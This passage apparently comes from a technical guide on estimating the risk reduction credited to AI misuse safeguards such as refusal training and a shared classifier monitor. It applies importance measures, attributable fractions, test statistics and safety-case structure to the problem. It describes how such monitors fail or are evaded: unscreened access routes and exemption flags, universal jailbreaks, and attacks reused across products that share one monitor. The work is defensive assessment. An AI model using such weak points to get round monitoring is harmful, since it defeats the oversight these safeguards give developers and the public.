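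The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, told the NRC that decisions are best based on the change in risk itself, such as the change in how often a reactor core would be damaged. The committee accepted importance measures when that change is hard to calculate, but listed several limitations. A group of components can be important even if no single member is, and an incomplete risk model distorts every importance value. For example, a fault tree that omits an exemption flag gives the flag no importance.

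The committee also called the thresholds somewhat arbitrary. In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely value exceeded 0.1. All three failures in the chat app have values above that, so the threshold wouldn't help a developer choose among them. The threshold suits models with many hundreds of components, most of which contribute very little.

### A measure that adds up

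Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the differential importance measure, or DIM, partly because decisions often affect several failures at once. It divides the change in risk from a small change in one probability by the change from small changes in all of them:

DIM of one failure = its Birnbaum value × its change ÷ sum of the same product over all failures

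The DIM values add up to 1, and a group's DIM is the sum of its members' values. The analyst must first decide what counts as a comparable change. One choice is to change every probability by the same amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, and another is to change each by the same proportion, such as 1% of its present value.

| Failure in the chat app | Same amount | Same proportion |
|---|---|---|
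| Refusal training misses | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Common-cause failure | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary miss by the monitor | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Refusal training ranks last in one column and first in the other. Borgonovo found similar reversals in an illustration using 20 failures from a nuclear risk model, though he had to invent some of the probabilities. One failure ranked fifteenth under proportional changes but first under changes of equal size.

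For most decisions about AI safeguards, proportional changes seem more realistic than equal absolute ones. Cutting a miss probability from 20% to 19% may take a little extra training, but cutting the monitor's ordinary misses from 2% to 1% would halve them. Equal absolute changes also can't be compared when the inputs have different units, such as attempts per year and percentage points of misses.

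DIM describes small changes around the present design, so it can't show what would happen if the developer removed a safeguard. It can also become out of date because, as Laitonen and Niemelä point out, changing a component's reliability changes the importance measures too. If the developer halved the chance of a common-cause failure to 2.5%, the Birnbaum value of refusal training in the chat app would fall from 0.069 to 0.0445, and further work on refusals would bring less benefit.

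### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty when they divide responsibility for disease among its causes. The attributable fraction of a risk factor is the share of cases that would disappear if the whole population had the risk of people without that factor. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains that fractions calculated one factor at a time usually add up to more than 100%. A heart attack that needed both high blood pressure and high cholesterol would not have happened if either had been absent, so it counts in full toward both fractions.

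The same applies to the remaining harm in the chat app. Either perfect refusals or a perfect monitor would eliminate all of it, so their attributable fractions are each 100% and add up to 200%.

Sometimes the separate fractions add up to too much simply because they are calculated from different totals. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that nobody has together. Their fractions are 0.167 and 0.375, which add up to 0.542, while the fraction for both exposures combined is about 0.445. The formula for each exposure leaves the other's extra cases out of the total. If both fractions used the full number of cases, they would be 0.111 and 0.333, and their sum would match the combined fraction. A developer should likewise check that percentages from different teams refer to the same total before looking for more complicated explanations.

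#### The averaging remedy

In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed removing risk factors one after another and recording how much disease each removal prevents. These amounts, called sequential attributable fractions, always add up to the joint effect, but each depends on when its factor is removed. Eide and Gefeller therefore averaged each factor's amount over every possible order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O’Connell, 2024) gives a formula for this average that has the same form as the Shapley value.

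In the stroke example, smoking alone accounts for 11.3% of strokes and high blood pressure for 26.9%. Removing both prevents 37.5%, slightly less than the sum, because either change alone would prevent some of the same strokes. With diabetes as a third factor, the averages are 26.4% for high blood pressure, 10.1% for smoking and 3.9% for diabetes. But removing diabetes after the other two would prevent only a further 2.3% of strokes, and a health service that had already dealt with those two would need this figure when considering diabetes.

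The averaging gives refusal training and the monitor equal blame for the chat app's remaining harm, although refusal training misses 20% of attempts and the monitor only 6.9%. Their shares of the credit for prevented harm were 43% and 57%, so an assessor can't use the same division for both credit and blame.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of safeguards, reaching about 3.6 million for ten. But Ferguson and O'Connell point out that the calculation needs only the joint effect of each of the 1,023 possible combinations. For longer lists, they suggest sampling about 1,000 orders at random. A developer would be more likely to lack reliable test results for most of the combinations than to lack the computing power to average them.

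#### Safeguards that affect each other

Removing one risk factor may change another. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, applied the method to ten risk factors from an international study of stroke. Together the ten accounted for 88.6% of strokes. The average share for physical inactivity was 16.5% when they counted only its direct effect and 19.5% when they included its effects through other factors, such as blood pressure.

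A monitor can have indirect effects too. If the developer uses flagged exchanges to improve refusal training, removing the monitor would eventually weaken the model's refusals. The monitor's removal effect of 0.186 in the chat app would then be too low. The estimate depends on the developer's account of how the safeguards influence each other, and that account may be wrong.

#### Objections to dividing causes

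Levine endorses Oscar Kempthorne's 1978 argument that dividing up causes is meaningless when several act together to produce an outcome. Averaging over orders makes the shares add up, but the division comes from the averaging rule. Each safeguard in the chat app gets half of the 0.745 because the rule treats both orders equally, and nothing about the blocked attempts supports that split.

One alternative is to leave the shared part undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights that add up to 100% to classes of "causal pies", the combinations of causes that together produce disease. A developer could similarly report that only refusal training would stop 5.5% of attempts in the chat app, only the monitor would stop 18.6%, and either would stop 74.5%. This is more informative than two Shapley values, because a reader can work out all three kinds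 of credit from it. With many safeguards, though, the list of combinations becomes too long to be useful.

Levine cautions that an attributable fraction means little unless someone specifies the intervention. For example, reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from reducing it through liposuction. "Removing the monitor" is just as vague, because the developer might switch it off overnight or replace it with a cheaper classifier after strengthening the model's refusals. The removal effect of 0.186 applies only to switching it off overnight.

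### Choosing a measure for each decision

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Choose a single safeguard for an unprotected product | Stand-alone effect |
| Keep or remove an existing safeguard | Removal effect |
| Choose the next safeguard to add | Added effect given the safeguards already there |
| Divide a total among teams or products | Shapley value |
| Choose a failure to eliminate | Risk reduction worth |
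| Decide which safeguards must not deteriorate | Risk achievement worth |
| Decide which estimates need better data | Birnbaum |
| Compare small improvements that affect several failures | DIM |

The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Suppose that maintaining refusal training for the chat app costs the equivalent of 0.1 units of harm a year. Removing the training would add only 0.055 units of expected harm a year, so on expected harm alone the developer should drop it, even though its Shapley value of 0.428 exceeds the cost. A developer that mainly fears the years when the monitor fails might still keep it, since it prevents 0.8 units of harm in such a year.

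Removal effects are reliable only for one decision at a time. Two reviews might each find that a different safeguard could be removed from the chat app, because the removal effects are only 0.055 and 0.186. If the developer acted on both reviews, it would lose all 0.986 units of protection. It needs to calculate the effect of all the changes together, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended for nuclear plants.

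Someone also has to decide whether to keep the monitor on behalf of all the products that share it. The monitor is worth 0.186 units a year to the chat app's team, so they would want to give it up if it cost 0.5. But removing it from all three products would raise expected harm from 0.117 to 1.7 units, so the developer should compare the cost with the difference, 1.583. If it keeps the monitor, it can use the Shapley values to divide the cost, with about 26% going to the chat app, 32% to the API and 43% to the coding agent. At a cost of 0.5, the chat app's share would be about 0.13, less than the 0.186 that the monitor is worth to it.

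## Testing the claim and writing it into a safety case

The credit in the running example depends on the monitor's ordinary miss probability, its coverage and its yearly chance of a common-cause failure. A developer with a real monitor has to estimate all three, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Main evidence | What that evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
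| Ordinary miss probability | 2% | Labelled tests, which count how many known harmful requests get through | How the monitor handles attack methods that nobody tried |
| Coverage | 100% | Traffic audits, and harmless test inputs sent through every access route | Whether the classifier recognises real attempts |
| Common-failure rate | 5% a year | Operating history and engineering review | Causes that nobody has noticed or thought of |

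### Counting misses in labelled tests

Suppose testers send the monitor *n* harmful requests and it stops them all. If its true miss probability is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

With 150 clean tests, a developer can claim a miss probability of at most 2%. With 3,000, the bound is 0.1%.

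If the monitor misses 2% of attempts, it would get through 150 tests without a miss only about 5% of the time. In 1,000 independent tests it would miss about 20, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate near 2.9%. The running example calculates averages, so it uses the best estimate of 2%, but a developer should report the upper bound too.

Tests are often not independent, because a test set may contain many versions of the same attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer make variations of it and give them to other testers to measure how quickly the safeguards adapt. The results are informative about that jailbreak but reveal little about jailbreaks that nobody has found.

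Statisticians correct for similar cases by calculating how many independent tests a set is worth:

effective tests = tests ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the result of one test doesn't help predict the others in its group, and 1 if all tests in a group have the same result. With a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests in 30 groups of 100 provide as much information as 3,000 ÷ 10.9, or about 275, independent tests. If the monitor stops everything in the tests, the upper bound is then about 1.1%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 tests were independent.

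| Test set, with a correlation of 0.1 | Tests | Worth in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attack methods, 100 versions of each | 3,000 | 275 |
| 30 attack methods, 200 versions of each | 6,000 | 287 |
| 60 attack methods, 100 versions of each | 6,000 | 550 |

Testing 30 methods with this correlation never gives more information than 300 independent tests would, however many versions of each method the testers write. A developer with money for another 3,000 tests should therefore spend it on new methods.

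The developer also has to estimate the correlation, and a clean result can't be used for this because every test had the same outcome. The developer can estimate it from earlier tests in which some attacks succeeded, or assume the worst case and count each method as a single test. Under that assumption, thirty clean methods would give an upper bound of about 10%.

All these bounds apply only to the kinds of attack in the test set. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the attackers in question, have at least the same resources, earn money for each success, and own no shares in the developer. The attackers they consider are novices with less than $30,000, so even a very good result wouldn't support a claim about a well-funded group. Results also become outdated as attacks improve. Anthropic reports that its automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human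 bounty submission on all 8 questions and 3 classifier generations it compared.

### Pooling results from different deployments

A developer can pool test results across deployments when the classifier does the same job in each. That requires the same classifier version and threshold, the same amount of surrounding text as input, and similar attempts for it to detect.

Suppose testers find 8 misses in 400 attempts in the chat app and 6 in 300 in the API. Both rates are 2%, and combining them is reasonable if the conditions hold. In the coding agent, testers have made only 20 attempts and found no misses. Adding those gives 14 misses in 720 attempts, or 1.9%, but this is weak evidence about the coding agent because 700 of the attempts were in the other two products. The coding agent's own result is compatible with a miss probability of up to 14%, and an attack spread over a long coding task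 may be much harder to recognise.

The developer should run enough separate tests on the coding agent to detect a difference that matters. About 30 clean, independent tests would lower the agent's upper bound to 10%, and 150 would lower it to 2%.

Pooling also doesn't show how often an attack that works in one deployment works in another. To find that out, testers have to send the same attempts to each deployment and compare the results attempt by attempt.

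### Checking coverage

A traffic audit compares the number of requests each product serves with the number the classifier scores. The count of served requests has to come from a system that doesn't depend on the classifier's logs, since the flag behind Anthropic's eleven-month gap switched off both screening and logging. Comparing complete counts is better than checking a random sample, because a sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing an unscreened route that carries 0.1% of traffic.

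A developer can directly test whether a classifier covers each access route, meaning any combination of product, account type and settings that changes how the software handles a request. The developer sets the classifier to flag a harmless, meaningless phrase, sends the phrase through every route and checks whether it is flagged. The test input must have the same settings as real traffic, or it may take a different path. The list of routes should also include deliberate exemptions, such as the one for Anthropic's vetted users, and record their coverage as zero.

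The number of routes tested matters more than the number of inputs, because a thousand test inputs sent through the chat app don't test a feedback platform with its own settings. Repeating the test also limits how long a gap can last. With a daily test on every route, someone would probably discover a forgotten exemption within a day.

### Estimating the common-failure rate

Three products that have run behind one monitor for two years provide two years of evidence about the monitor's common-cause failures. Counting six years would treat the shared monitor as three independent ones. If no common-cause failure occurred in those two years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of one is 78%. Counting six years would wrongly lower that bound to 39%.

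Neither figure is close to the 5% in the running example. To support a rate of 5% from the record alone, a developer would need about 60 failure-free years, since 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05. The developer may retrain the classifier several times a year, so it cannot build a record that long.

The six product-years do count as evidence about failures that affect one product at a time, such as an exemption flag that only the coding agent uses. But a period should count as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A log of known faults would have shown Anthropic's eleven-month gap as eleven months without a failure until someone discovered it.

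Most of the evidence therefore has to come from engineering review. Reviewers can work from a table of shared parts like the earlier one, and test some entries by switching parts off in a copy of the system and checking whether traffic stops or an alarm goes off.

An assessor can combine the review with the operating record by deciding how many years of observation the review should count as. If it counts as one failure in 20 years, the starting estimate is 5% a year. Two failure-free years lower it to 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5%. The result still depends almost entirely on the review, and the safety case should make that clear.

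#### The limit on credit

The common-failure rate, *F*, limits the credit for even a perfectly accurate classifier:

average miss probability = *F* + (1 − *F*) × *m*

With *F* at 5%, more accurate classification soon stops helping:

| Ordinary miss probability | Clean, independent tests needed to support it | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 14.5 |
| 1% | 300 | 16.8 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 19.6 |
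| 0.01% | 30,000 | Just under 20 |

A developer that wants to claim a 100-fold reduction in risk needs a common-failure rate below 1%, however many labelled tests it runs. Showing this from the operating record alone would take 300 failure-free years.

Better checks of coverage can reduce risk more than better classification. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from routing faults that last a whole year because nobody looks for them. If the developer sends test inputs through every route once a month, it will find such a fault after half a month on average. Their contribution then falls from 2 percentage points to less than 0.1, and the risk reduction factor rises from 14.5 to 19.9. If the developer left the routing faults alone and instead eliminated every ordinary miss by the classifier, the factor would rise to 20.

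### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on a test result, an engineering fact or an expert's judgement. A claim can include a probability, which is separate from the developer's confidence in the claim. For example, a developer might claim that the monitor's average miss probability is at most 6.9% and be 95% confident that the argument for this is sound.

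High confidence is hard to reach when an argument has many parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with only seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim of that part, the developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that developers can achieve this when the judgements concern uncertain future events.

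Their calculation assumes that the components are independent, but safety cases for products that share a monitor are not. Suppose the chat app, the API and the coding agent each have a safety case with 95% confidence. If the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all three cases are sound is 86%. If every doubt concerns the shared monitor, the chance is 95%, but in the other 5% all three cases are wrong together. An executive who reads the three cases as separate documents might think the assurances they give are independent.

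Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws in the argument, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. For a shared monitor, at least one of them should read the safety cases for all the products side by side.

### A published safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer claims that its safeguards keep the assistant's risk below a set threshold. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans and daily updates against new jailbreaks.

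The developer measures how much time the safeguards add to an attack, rather than a miss probability. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets in the time spent. Instead of banning testers, the developer adds time to their totals for each ban they would have received, based on a separate test of how hard it is to open a new account.

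The developer then puts these times into a model of how long attackers are willing to persist. Suppose a project needs 100 answers, which take ten weeks to get without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another 15 weeks. An attacker would then have the same chance of success after 25 weeks as after ten without safeguards. If 30% of attackers would persist for ten weeks but only 3% for 25, the safeguards would prevent nine in ten successes.

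This example case covers one assistant behind an API and doesn't deal with safeguards that several deployments share. A developer could extend it, but couldn't simply add up the evasion times for different products. An attacker who spends 15 weeks finding a way past the monitor in the chat app may be able to use the same method in the API immediately. Testers should therefore have access to every product behind the monitor and be free to look for the weakest one.

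The model also assumes that attempts are independent. This is acceptable for estimating expected harm, which the developer claims to limit, but not for estimating the chance of simultaneous harm.

Clymer and colleagues do simulate all safeguards failing at once. They release a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, and treat the assistant as having no safeguards from then on. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month is quick enough. If three similar assistants shared those safeguards and the threshold applied to their combined risk, that risk would rise about three times as fast, leaving the developer less than three months. The developer would have even less time if news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers, which the simulation assumes does not happen.

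The weakest part of the case for a shared monitor is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for it is that the developer has committed to procedures and that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic's gap arose without an outsider or a decision to remove anything. A developer should therefore add its coverage tests as evidence, with a separate result for each access route.

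### Two methods for modelling AI risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for turning a scenario into a numerical estimate. It uses the same four quantities as the cyberattack models described earlier. Experts estimate their values, and a computer combines them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability can depend on others.

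The method guards against double counting in several ways. Analysts leave out a step if it would fail for the same reasons as an earlier step. When several events have a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, analysts can give them a common parent in the network. When two routes to success share a step, analysts calculate that step once.

For example, suppose two attacks both need an exemption flag that has a 5% chance of being present. If it is present, each attack succeeds half the time, independently of the other, so each has a 2.5% chance of success overall. Treating the attacks as unrelated gives a 4.9% chance that at least one succeeds. But both depend on the same flag, and at least one succeeds 75% of the time when it is present, so the correct figure is 0.05 × 0.75, or about 3.8%.

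None of the six steps involves identifying which safeguards several deployments share, but the network can represent them. The monitor's state would be the common parent of a miss in the chat app, the API and the coding agent, and with the running example's figures the network would give the same 5.0% chance of harm in all three. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model every dependence. For example, they leave out the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although more people may try when success is more likely.

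They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The test was small and had only one reviewer, but a developer could plant errors in its own assessments in the same way with little effort.

In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, the assessor examines one AI system at a time and records its intended uses, deployment context and safeguards. If a developer assessed its products as three systems, a monitor they shared would appear in three records, and somebody would have to connect them. The framework's correlation category covers risks that spread because many organisations adopt similar models, and Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks for scenarios that depend on one another. An assessor could use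 either to describe a shared monitor, but would still need to supply the joint probabilities.

The framework's documentation rules are directly useful. For every scenario, assessors record their main assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, the known uncertainties, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that wanting a manageable argument can lead safety case writers to define the system's use too narrowly.

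### Company-wide reports and the EU Code

A company-wide report avoids some of the problems of assessing each product separately. Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that the company has committed to publishing one every three to six months. The reports also cover models used internally when Anthropic decides they could add significant risk beyond that of its public models.

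Anthropic arranges the reports by type of harm. It then groups its safeguards against non-novel chemical and biological weapons by class of model, and lists real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme under the more capable class. This makes it easier to describe a shared classifier once, but readers of a list organised by model class can miss an access route where those safeguards don't run. A table of access routes would have been more likely to expose the gap on the feedback platforms.

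Williams and Freund consider the reports valuable but say they still rely largely on the company's own account. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to govern the company, to request an outside review. thezvi notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time. He adds that the report's coverage ends a month before publication, which is a long gap for a monitor whose version or settings can change in a day.

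The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets similar expectations. Williams and Freund say it makes the relevant provisions of the EU's AI Act more concrete. They also say the information in Anthropic's reports appears broadly consistent with the Code's expectations for companies' safety and security reports. Anthropic counts the Code among the rules that have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to Murray and colleagues, the Code emphasises systematic risk modelling and covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

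These descriptions don't make clear whether a company must identify safeguards that several products share, so a developer subject to the Code would have to check its wording. A report that satisfies the Code might not address double counting.

### A credit record for the running example

A credit record documents how much protection an assessment attributes to the monitor and why. The developer in the running example could keep one record for all three deployments. The evidence and dates below are invented, like the rest of the example.

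| Entry | Claim | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A user obtains seriously harmful help; each deployment faces one attempt a year, and each miss causes one unit of harm | Threat review, August 2026; assumes that the three attempts come from different attackers with separate aims |
| Deployments | Chat app, API and coding agent, all with classifier version 7 and the same threshold | Configuration check, 1 October 2026 |
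| Coverage | 100% on all 14 access routes | Daily test inputs and a monthly comparison of traffic counts, last checked on 1 October 2026 |
| Ordinary miss probability | 2%, with an upper bound of about 4% | 60 misses in 3,000 labelled tests, September 2026: 18 in the chat app, 19 in the API and 23 in the coding agent, with 1,000 tests in each |
| Common causes | 5% chance a year of a failure that affects all three deployments | Engineering review, August 2026; two failure-free years add little |
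| Credit for each deployment | Average miss probability 0.069, risk reduction factor 14.5 | Calculated from the entries above |
| All three together | Expected harm 0.207 units instead of 3; 10.6% chance of harm in at least one, 5.0% in all three | Calculated separately for normal and bad years |
| Other credited layers | None | Refusal training has its own record |

The upper bound of 4% allows for the similarity between tests. The testers used 30 attack methods, and with a correlation of 0.1 between tests that use the same method, their 3,000 tests give about as much information as 275 independent ones. If all the tests had been independent, the bound would have been about 2.5%. The three products' miss rates are close enough to pool.

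If the developer also credits refusal training in the chat app and the API, using the earlier miss probabilities of 20% and 50%, expected harm falls to 0.117 units. The record would then need evidence that the two safeguards miss attempts independently. Shapley values can divide the credit between them, but the record should state the combined risk first.

Readers also need to know which assumptions matter most:

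| Change to one input | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5 |
| Coverage is 99% | 12.8 |
| Ordinary miss probability is 4% | 11.4 |
| Common-failure rate is 10% | 8.5 |

The common-failure rate has the largest effect and the weakest evidence, so the next month of work should probably go into the engineering review.

Finally, the record lists the events that reopen the claim and what happens to the credit in the meantime:

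| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the classifier, its threshold or its written policy | Repeat the labelled tests before release; results for version 7 don't carry over |
| A new model goes behind the monitor | Test the new combination before claiming credit for it |
| Someone adds an access route or an exemption | Give that route no credit until a test input passes |
| A test input fails to raise a flag | Remove the credit for that route, and check every route that uses the same software |
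| A jailbreak works in one deployment | Assume that it works in all three until tests show otherwise |
| An attacker moves between products | Recalculate by counting attackers instead of attempts |
| Labelled tests are six months old | Repeat them with new attack methods |

The six-month limit is a judgement, and a developer whose attackers adapt quickly might choose one month. Each product's safety case should refer to this record instead of copying its figures. That way, when an event reopens the claim, all three cases lose the credit on the same day, including those for products whose own settings haven't changed.
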